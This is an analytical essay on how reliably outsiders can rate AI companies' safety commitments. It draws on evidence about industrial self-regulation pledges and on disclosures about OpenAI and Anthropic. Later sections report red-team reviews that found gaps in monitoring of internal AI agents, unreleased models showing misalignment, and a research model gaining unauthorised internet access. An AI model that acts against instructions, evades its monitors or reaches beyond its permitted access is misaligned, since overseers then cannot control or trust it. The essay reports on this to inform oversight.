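Agreement between raters is harder to estimate for AI developers because there are far fewer of them. With 924 companies, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.54 between raters runs from about 0.49 to 0.58. With the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, it would run from about −0.2 to 0.9, a range that includes both almost no agreement and very close agreement. With so few companies, researchers also could not reliably estimate how much of the disagreement comes from scope, measurement and weight.

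AI raters also have no outcome as useful as toxic emissions to check their ratings against. Large polluters release chemicals every year and report the amounts to the government. The catastrophes that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent should be rare even at careless companies. As an invented example, if a careless company had a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and a careful one had a 0.5% chance, about 90% of careless companies and 98% of careful ones would go five years without an accident. Five years without an accident should then raise someone's estimate that a company is careful from 50% to only about 52%. Smaller incidents are more common, but they may be weak evidence of how a company handles the largest risks.

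Most AI scorecards come from non-profits and academics who do not depend on selling them to investors, so they have less reason than Refinitiv to make old scores look predictive. They may still have strong opinions about AI policy, and they have less money to check what companies tell them. ESG raters can employ far more people. Each of the three that Christensen and colleagues studied had more than 150 analysts.

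AI companies also change faster than most of the businesses that ESG raters cover. KLD's concerns predicted emissions partly because a factory that pollutes heavily one year usually does so the next. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that this persistence accounted for 73% of the link between concerns and later emissions. An AI company can release several new models and rewrite its safety framework within two years, so its past record probably predicts its later behavior less well than a factory's does.

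## What became of corporate pledges in other industries

An AI company's safety framework is largely a set of promises, most of which the company has not yet had to keep. Companies in older industries have also made public promises, and researchers have compared some of those promises with pollution records, fines and company rules.

### The chemical industry promises to clean up

In 1984 a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

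The codes listed actions but set no pollution targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* a company could have met by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

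King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the reports on toxic releases that US factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

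Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than expected for their size and branch of the industry. After 1990, members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully report large reductions without outperforming non-members.

### The selection problem

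The slower improvement doesn't show that joining made companies worse, because companies chose whether to join. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the companies that sign a pledge break a labour law each year, both before and after signing, compared with 40% of companies that never sign. Someone who looked only at the years after signing would see a gap of 20 points and might blame the pledge, although it had changed nothing. A better estimate compares changes:

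effect of signing = change among signatories − change among non-signatories

In this example, the estimate is correctly zero. But this method removes only differences that stay the same over time. A company that has already ordered cleaner equipment may sign a pledge because it expects good results, and its emissions would have fallen anyway.

King and Lenox ran a second analysis that accounted for lasting differences between companies by comparing each company with its own record, and the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This was a weak test, because it could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and membership rose only from 130 to 160. The researchers found no evidence that the programme had sped up members' improvement, but they advised caution about concluding that the programme had slowed it. Members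 may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Unlike someone evaluating the programme, a rater only needs to know whether companies that make a pledge are more likely to be careful, even if the pledge isn't the reason. In 1990, membership of Responsible Care was a mildly bad sign. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies had more to gain from joining, because a shared programme made it harder for outsiders to tell companies apart.

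Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed selection differently, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that would influence a company's decision to join but not directly affect pollution at a particular plant, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. Comparing two similar plants comes closer to an experiment if they differ mainly in whether their sister plants gave the parent company a reason to join. The method fails if sister plants affect a plant's pollution in some other way, for example by sharing engineers with it.

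In a review of the debate, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this second study, along with King and Lenox's, as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counterproductive. They also cite research that found such programmes quite effective.

The same two researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which examined accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The difference may arise because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from its pollution. A pledge may work better when it helps companies do what is already in their interest.

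The programme later became stricter. The industry responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* says that Responsible Care began to require independent certification of every participant in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal government report directly credited his research with Lenox with helping the programme achieve its promise.

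### Programmes with outside checks

Like the early Responsible Care codes, ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment, requires procedures but sets no limits on emissions. The main difference is that a facility must pass an audit by an outside certifier. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified facilities in the United States reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. They accounted for each facility's past emissions and compliance with regulations, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

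The US nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has stronger backing. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet" because operators knew it could step in if they ignored the industry's inspectors.

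These comparisons suggest that outside checks matter, but do not isolate their effect. The nuclear programme had fewer companies to supervise than Responsible Care did, and regulation limited competition among the nuclear companies. AI developers compete much harder, so a programme copied from the nuclear industry might work less well for them.

### The Business Roundtable promises to serve everyone

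In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. Since 1997 it had held that companies exist mainly to serve shareholders. The 181 chief executives who signed the new statement committed to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Many newspapers treated the statement as a turning point.

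To see whether companies that signed the Business Roundtable's statement intended to change, Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita surveyed them for *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They found that the chief executives had generally not asked their boards to approve the statement, although boards normally approve major decisions. In a newspaper article, *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), they inferred that the executives did not see signing as a major decision. They acknowledged that some executives may have thought their companies already treated everyone well enough. The Roundtable's president disputed the inference, as did an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020).

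In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) then examined more than 600 documents from 128 signatory companies. In the two years after the statement, 105 of the companies updated their governance guidelines, which describe what the board should pursue. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests, without mentioning anyone else's.

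Shareholders also asked 26 of the companies to act on the statement. All 26 opposed the proposals, and most said explicitly that signing required no changes. Bebchuk and Tallarita found no company that tied directors' pay to the interests of employees, customers or communities.

The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, defended its members on the first anniversary, writing that companies had "held to their commitments". Bebchuk and Tallarita cannot fully rebut this, because their evidence comes from documents and has no comparison group of companies that did not sign. A company can treat its workers better without amending its guidelines, just as an AI company can improve its security without updating its safety framework.

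Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, looked at conduct instead. They compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other public companies, using a database of penalties of more than $5,000 for breaking federal law. Signatories are unusually large, so the researchers gave more weight to similar non-signatories so that the two groups matched on size, profitability, growth, debt and several other financial measures. They compared 2018, the last full year before the statement, with 2020.

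| Type of violation | Share of the weighted sample with at least one in a year | How much likelier signatories were to have one |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 54.3% | 21.2 percentage points |
| Labour | 37.8% | 14.3 percentage points |
| Environmental | 19.7% | 10.8 percentage points |

The two groups have equal weight in the sample, so the first row implies that roughly 65% of signatories had a violation in a given year, compared with 44% of similar companies. Signatories should have had fewer violations than their peers if they had already been treating workers and the environment well, and the gap should have narrowed by 2020 if they had signed because they meant to improve. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found neither pattern, and a second comparison, using the two years before and the two years after the statement, gave the same result.

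The weighting can only match characteristics that the researchers measured. A company with more factories, for example, may attract more inspectors than a financially similar company with fewer. Many of the violations may also have been minor, since the median fine for breaking workplace safety rules was under $10,000. The researchers argue, however, that the fines probably understate the harm considerably. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that the signatories were already unusually responsible employers.

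Two leading commercial ESG raters nevertheless scored the signatories higher than the comparison companies. Raghunandan and Rajgopal attribute this to the raters' tendency to reward voluntary disclosure. In earlier work, they had found that such disclosure was unrelated to companies' compliance records.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, defend the statement as a credible signal, because insincere signatories are more likely to act against it later and be publicly shamed. On this argument, the statement is useful to investors if the right executives choose to sign, even if signing changes nobody's behaviour.

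They found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher ESG scores from Refinitiv, both in 2019 and later. The scores are weak evidence because such ratings depend heavily on disclosure and Refinitiv has often rewritten them. Leaving Russia is better evidence because it meant giving up business, but the difference was small, and large, well-known companies may have faced more pressure to leave. The violation records are more convincing evidence of how signatories treat their workers because government agencies produced them.

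### Climate targets that came due

A climate target is much easier to check than a promise to serve everyone, because it usually contains a number and a date. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for 2020, using the companies' own reports to CDP, a large database of climate disclosures. The average target was a 24% cut in emissions.

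| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it without giving a final result, while still reporting other information to CDP. The airline Finnair, for example, had a target for 2020 but did not mention it in that year's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

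Some companies dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one, and on average, companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But the researchers could calculate the results for disappeared targets that covered total emissions, and 63% of those would have failed. If the same rate applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 202 of them missed their targets. That would bring the total number of failures to 290, or 28% of all the companies instead of 8%.

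News media reported only three of the 88 companies' failures to meet their targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant overall effect of these failures on companies' share prices, environmental ratings or media image. Yet companies' environmental ratings and media image had improved when they first announced the targets.

The three companies whose failures made the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted them in their own reports. After articles with the failure in the headline, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4.2% worse, though two cases could be a coincidence. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that missed targets, and only 26 of those companies had admitted a miss, so outsiders may have punished only the most candid companies. A rater who marks down an AI company for openly withdrawing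 a promise, but overlooks one that quietly stops mentioning its promise, would also encourage companies to stay silent about promises they drop.

Jiang and colleagues compared only companies with targets, so they could measure how often companies kept their promises but not whether the promises reduced emissions. Companies may have chosen targets they expected to reach anyway. Companies with 2020 targets had better environmental records than other companies reporting to CDP, so having a target was a mildly good sign about a company's record, unlike joining Responsible Care.

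Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite a study by Chava, Du and Malakar, which found that companies that discussed environmental topics on earnings calls later reduced their toxic releases. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that these discussions may be more informative than public statements because companies are often answering analysts' questions, which leaves them less room for self-promotion.

More recent climate targets do not look much more likely to be met. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025. Among those with a target for direct emissions from their own operations, 58% reported that these emissions had stayed flat or risen since 2021. These companies could still meet their targets, but they now have more to do in less time.

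Outside checks mostly cover a company's data, so they don't show whether it will keep its pledges. In 2024 about 70% of S&P 500 companies had an independent provider review their figures for direct emissions and purchased electricity. Tonello notes that such a review does not establish that emissions are falling or that the company has paid for the changes it needs to make. Similarly, an outside audit of an AI company's safety tests could confirm the results without showing that the company would act on them.

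Even an exact figure can mislead if companies can choose how to calculate it. Nvidia and T-Mobile both reported zero emissions from electricity in 2025 under a method that gives credit for buying renewable energy. Both had substantial emissions under the method that uses the average emissions of the local power grid.

### Which companies make specific promises

Leippold, Bingler and colleagues (2022), in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions*, used a language model to measure how vague companies' climate promises are. They analysed 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. The model sorted commitments into specific ones, which contain something measurable, and non-specific ones. An article for the investor network PRI explains how they turned this into an index:

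cheap talk index = non-specific commitments / all commitments

For example, "we will cut emissions by 30% by 2030" is specific, while "we will strive to reduce our footprint" is vague. A report with four specific promises and six vague ones would score 0.6, the share that are vague.

Companies that investor initiatives pressed individually and directly had less cheap talk. Endorsing a voluntary disclosure framework was not associated with the same improvement. Selection may explain part of the difference, because investors may choose to press companies that can already provide figures. But the result makes sense, since an investor in a meeting can follow up on a vague answer. Raters of AI companies could do the same by asking for the number or condition missing from a promise.

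### What the kept promises had in common

King's list of what effective industry programmes share starts with outside pressure, either from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The second item is clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties. The evidence from these industries broadly supports the list and suggests that specific terms and a deadline also help.

| Pledge | What it specified | Outside check | Cost of breaking it | What happened |
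|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear industry's programme | Standards for running plants | Yes | The regulator could shut the plant | Lower accident risk, according to Rees |
| ISO 14001 | Procedures | Yes, an audit | Loss of the certificate | Larger cuts in emissions than at uncertified facilities |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Procedures | None required | Expulsion, which never happened | No faster improvement in emissions than at other companies |
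| Climate targets for 2020 | A number and a date | Not of whether the company met the target | Very little | 61% reported success and 31% disappeared |
| Business Roundtable statement | Nothing measurable | None | Possible embarrassment | More violations than at similar companies, and no improvement |

ISO 14001 and early Responsible Care both required procedures without limiting emissions, but only ISO 14001 required outside checks, so the contrast between their results is the best reason to think that such checks matter. Giving a climate target a number and a date did not stop companies from abandoning it, but it let outsiders find out when they had. The Roundtable's statement had neither, so researchers chose their own measures of whether companies had kept it, and they disagreed. These are only five programmes, and they differ in many other ways.

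AI safety frameworks have only weak forms of some of these features. Many of their promises are vague, and most of the important ones take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability, not on a fixed date. The company usually runs the tests for that level itself, with limited outside checks. California's fines are small for a large developer, which can also avoid them by rewriting a promise before breaking it. Anthropic's nearly unchanged grade suggests that ratings may not add much of a penalty either. Frameworks are therefore closer to Responsible Care in the 1990s than to the nuclear industry's programme, and a rater should not assume that a company will keep an expensive promise just because it has published it.

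## What later came out about practice inside AI companies

Since 2024, journalists, lawyers, outside reviewers and the companies themselves have revealed some of what happens inside AI companies. Outsiders had usually already formed an impression of the company, so they can use each disclosure to check whether that impression was too favourable or too harsh.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

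In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The pledge looked like a sacrifice, because chips in use by a safety team cannot also train or run products.

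Outsiders disagreed about how much OpenAI's 20% computing pledge was worth. When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in spring 2024, one reader complained that the site gave OpenAI no credit for the pledge, which the reader considered huge. A reply pointed out that the 20% applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which might be very little by 2027. Someone else had heard OpenAI employees grumble that the Superalignment team had too much computing power, and had noticed that team members treated it as a real asset.

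*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Kahn's half-dozen sources said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including spare capacity between quarterly budgets. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work.

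The sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly replied to Leike, thanking him and promising rigorous testing of new models.

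The pledge was also less precise than it looked. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and mentioned three possible interpretations. The table applies them to a hypothetical case in which OpenAI's computing power doubles every year.

| Reading of the promise | Team's share of all computing power, year 1 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
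| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 and still said it was keeping its word. Outsiders could not have proved otherwise before July 2027. Disbanding the team made it hard to believe that OpenAI would catch up later, though the company might still have argued that safety research by its other teams counted.

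People who treated the pledge as a large sacrifice overrated OpenAI. The person who read the wording closely was closer to the truth, without any inside information. Second-hand knowledge of the company was less helpful, because colleagues can think a team has more than its fair share of chips even when it has far fewer than the company promised.

### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their equity (shares in the company) or both. In May 2024 the news site Vox had reported that OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. According to Kahn, OpenAI could take back vested (already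 earned) equity from anyone who broke the agreement. It had also told staff they would forfeit their equity if they refused to sign.

Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing such terms. According to Business Insider, Altman signed one set, the incorporation documents for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, on April 10, 2023. His signature does not prove that he had read the relevant passages. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism, and said it would remove the ban from its standard paperwork.

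The agreements concerned employment, not dangerous models, but they affected the evidence available to raters because former staff are among the few people who can say whether a company follows its own safety policies. Before May 2024, an outsider might reasonably have been reassured that so few of them complained about OpenAI. That impression was too favourable, and outsiders could not correct for the agreements because the people who signed them could not say they existed.

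The same problem may affect other companies. One critic wrote, citing private information, that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign confidential agreements not to disparage it, although the critic knew of no threat to their vested equity. After what happened at OpenAI, a lack of complaints from staff deserves very little weight unless a company publishes the terms on which people leave.

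### Promises that anyone could check

Outsiders can discover some broken promises without a leak. Mistral and Z.ai, for example, missed the February 2025 deadline for the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. A rater who gave them credit for the promise in 2024 would have had to withdraw that credit.

Model cards are harder to judge, because a missing card may just be late. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, but its card for the model is dated August 20, about six weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. A rater who checked on the day of each release would have recorded both cards as missing, though both were out by September.

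The first rater's record is more useful for judging commitment. A safety report matters most before many people start using a model, and a company that cares about outside scrutiny can finish it before launch. But xAI did later publish results for Grok 4, so anyone who assumed in July 2025 that it never would was too harsh.

### Filings and testimony

Companies have more reason to be accurate when a false statement could cost them money in court. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document a US company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Once such a statement takes effect, investors can sue over important facts that it misstates or misleadingly omits. Anthropic's had not yet taken effect, according to its cover page.

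Anthropic's S-1 filing broadly matches what the company's leaders had already said in public about the dangers of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker evidence of concern than it sounds, because a company that lists a risk is harder to sue if the risk comes true, which gives lawyers good reason to list every danger they can think of.

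Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the list contains little about risks to people other than investors. This is a fair description of most such filings, which exist to protect buyers of shares, so raters cannot use one as a substitute for a safety report.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic was playing down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. By his account, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will adopt other measures to slow AI development only if the whole industry does.

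Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's founders would largely run the company through a special class of shares and, together with employees, could overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its board. Before the filing, the *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a B for governance, the best grade of any company. Reviewers who gave much credit for the trust may want to reconsider.

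This filing and Anthropic's safety policies have different audiences. Investors may worry that a company will give up profits for safety, so a filing is likely to understate its willingness to do so. Regulators and many job applicants worry that the company will put profits first, so a safety policy is likely to overstate that willingness. Anthropic's actual willingness probably lies somewhere in between.

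The filing deserves somewhat more weight on this point, because investors could sue if Anthropic hid a definite plan to sacrifice a lot of revenue. The company's lawyers therefore had a reason to mention any such plan. But they had less reason to describe what its managers might do in a situation that nobody has planned for, which is where commitment matters most. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not settle the question either, because it allows the directors to weigh the public interest against profit but largely leaves them to decide how much weight the public interest gets.

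Lawsuits can put executives under oath and make internal messages public, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has done. But the subject of a lawsuit limits what outsiders learn from it. Musk's case is mainly about whether OpenAI betrayed its non-profit origins, so its exhibits are a much better source on the founders' plans and quarrels than on how well the company tests its models. Each side also chooses exhibits that help it win, and Musk runs a competing AI developer.

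### Reviews of how companies monitor their own AI

AI companies use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and they monitor the agents for signs of acting against instructions. Customers never see this work, so until recently outsiders had only the companies' own descriptions of it.

In early 2026 a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems with the company's help (METR, 2026). Anthropic had described many of these systems in a public report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the report's major claims, so readers who had trusted those claims were roughly correct, at least for the systems METR examined.

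OpenAI had also publicly described how it monitors its agents, but Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found that the monitoring was incomplete as of July 21, 2026. A week after their findings appeared, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it was by then monitoring every reinforcement learning run (a kind of training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

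Anyone who assumed full coverage from OpenAI's earlier description gave the company too much credit. Its response is a good sign, but outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account for most of it until someone reviews the new system.

These two reviews do not show that Anthropic monitors its agents better than OpenAI does, because they took place months apart and covered partly different questions. The review at Anthropic tested a selection of systems against claims in a particular report, while a main aim of the one at OpenAI was to estimate how much of the agents' activity the company monitored at all.

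### When practice went beyond the documents

Some disclosures should raise an outsider's opinion of a company. The best examples are three pauses at OpenAI in 2026.

In July OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had given some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and that the model had then failed in ways earlier tests had not caught. The company said it paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz called this a good sign for safety, because the company took the system down even though colleagues loved it and losing it slowed the company's own work. Mowshowitz agreed that the pause was good news, but thought it was bad that such a step counted as good news.

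As of August, the company had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and was keeping a larger training run on hold while it prepared new safeguards. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably do what their developers intended. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it needed a broader approach than its current safety framework.

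The third pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls it has adopted since, including a ban on live internet access during training of its most advanced models.

OpenAI paused some of its own work three times in about three months, without waiting for rivals to do the same. Someone who had read only its safety framework would probably not have expected this, and its leaders had publicly endorsed a pause only if rivals stopped too. An outsider who concluded from these sources that OpenAI would never slow down by itself judged it too harshly.

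These pauses are only moderate evidence of commitment. All but the hold on the larger training run were short, and all three followed a visible problem. A developer has commercial reasons to fix a model that ignores instructions, because customers would not want it. Holding back a finished, profitable model for six months while a rival took its customers would be a harder test. Outsiders learned about all three pauses from OpenAI or its executives and could not confirm how much work had stopped.

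Google may be another company whose practice is better than its documents. In the discussion after the launch of AI Lab Watch, a few outsiders who followed the industry thought Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had far more experience protecting valuable data. Stein-Perlman shared this impression but had not found a way to score it from public information. No disclosure has confirmed or contradicted it.

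### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The way outsiders learn about a company's practices has a lot to do with whether the news is good or bad.

| What came out | How outsiders learned of it | Earlier impression from public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment got far less computing power than promised | Anonymous staff, through a journalist | Too favourable, for those who took the pledge at face value |
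| OpenAI restricted criticism by former staff | Leaked documents | Too favourable |
| Anthropic's main claims about monitoring held up | A reviewer whom Anthropic let in | About right |
| OpenAI's monitoring had been incomplete | Reviewers whom OpenAI let in | Too favourable, for those who assumed full coverage |
| OpenAI paused some of its work three times | OpenAI and its executives | Too harsh, for those who expected no pause |

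Outsiders are more likely to learn about broken promises than kept ones, because staff rarely risk their careers to tell a journalist that their employer kept a promise, and few newspapers would print the story. Suppose that AI companies make 100 promises, keep 70 and break 30. If outsiders learn about half of the broken promises but only a tenth of the kept ones, they will know of 15 broken promises and 7 kept ones. Judging from those 22, companies would seem to have broken 68% of their promises, when they actually broke 30%.

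Companies' own disclosures are biased in the opposite direction from leaks. A company is more likely to announce a pause it ordered than one its safety team asked for and did not get. Combining these announcements with the leaks does not produce a fair sample, because nobody knows how many cases of either kind remain hidden.

A company can also look worse because it is more open. Suppose that one company has 10 weaknesses in its safeguards and invites in reviewers, who find and publish 8. Another company has 30 weaknesses and admits nobody, and leaks reveal 3. The open company now has a record of 8 known weaknesses against 3, although it is much safer. In principle, outsiders could correct for this:

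estimated weaknesses = known weaknesses / chance that a weakness becomes known

The correction gives 8 / 0.8 = 10 for the open company and 3 / 0.1 = 30 for the closed one. But in real cases outsiders can only guess at the chances, which are 0.8 and 0.1 here.

OpenAI is the clearest example of this problem. In September 2026 it began publishing voluntary reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports covering the previous six months. A rater who counted them against OpenAI would reward any competitor that had seen the same behaviour and kept quiet. OpenAI still decides what to investigate and publish, so there may have been more than six problems.

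The available cases also come mostly from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many journalists cover them, some of their former employees have been willing to talk, and both have given outside reviewers access. Hardly any comparable evidence exists about Mistral or DeepSeek.

Disclosures can therefore test a specific belief about one company, such as that OpenAI was giving a safety team a fifth of its 2023 computing power. They cannot show which company is the most careful. They also cannot show how often ratings are wrong overall, because journalists and reviewers did not choose their subjects at random.

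### What auditors could see

An audit would reduce this bias by examining matters that nobody had leaked or announced. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information cannot support well-founded trust in the most advanced developers. Readers usually cannot tell how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. The paper defines an audit as a rigorous check of a company's claims, systems and practices by outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information.

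The paper's many listed contributors include people involved in scorecards, among them Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the transparency index, and two people from SaferAI. Contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits. But the paper's argument about public information fits the cases at OpenAI, where the decisive evidence was in budgets, contracts and internal systems.

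Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Where it stood in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about particular systems | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all advanced developers |
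| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the whole company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions | Not yet feasible |

The proposed access includes records of how a company divides its computing power, records of its decisions, and interviews with staff. An auditor with such access to OpenAI in late 2023 could have compared Superalignment's quarterly budget with the promised 20%. The auditor would first have had to ask what the promise meant, which alone might have forced OpenAI to clarify it months before the leaks. An auditor who asked for the company's standard contracts could also have found the exit agreements.

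Recent reviews have had some of this access. Rein and Kaufman, who work for METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, spent three weeks with OpenAI's internal code, monitor settings and documentation. They interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers and gave the company a 61-page report. Public documents could not have replaced this access. But the review was a pilot on one subject, and the reviewers did not set out to judge whether OpenAI would put safety ahead of profit.

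Companies also still control how much reviewers see. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews. In a separate METR investigation of how agents had behaved at OpenAI, the investigators were due to spend two days on the premises. OpenAI then invited them back twice because the data in earlier versions of their report had limitations. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but the investigators depended on its goodwill to get them.

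Even a thorough audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the company. They propose an official body to oversee auditors, like the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States. Without such rules, a company could shop around for an auditor who asks easy questions.

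An auditor would still have to judge what managers would do in a future crisis from records of past conflicts between safety and profit, including those in which the company chose profit.

### What the law and the White House require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state some of the information that outsiders lack. A large developer must publish a framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the developer's compliance with its framework, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

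The law bars contracts that stop staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. That would weaken an agreement like OpenAI's, but only for those staff and such reports. The law would probably not have settled the dispute over computing power, because a broken promise was not necessarily false when the company made it, and the wording was open to interpretation.

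SB 53 requires a developer to explain in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but does not require it to hire an outside auditor. The explanation is again the company's own description. The incident reports are confidential, and the state's annual summary, due from January 2027, must be anonymous. The summary may show whether incidents are becoming more common across the industry, but raters will not be able to use it to compare companies.

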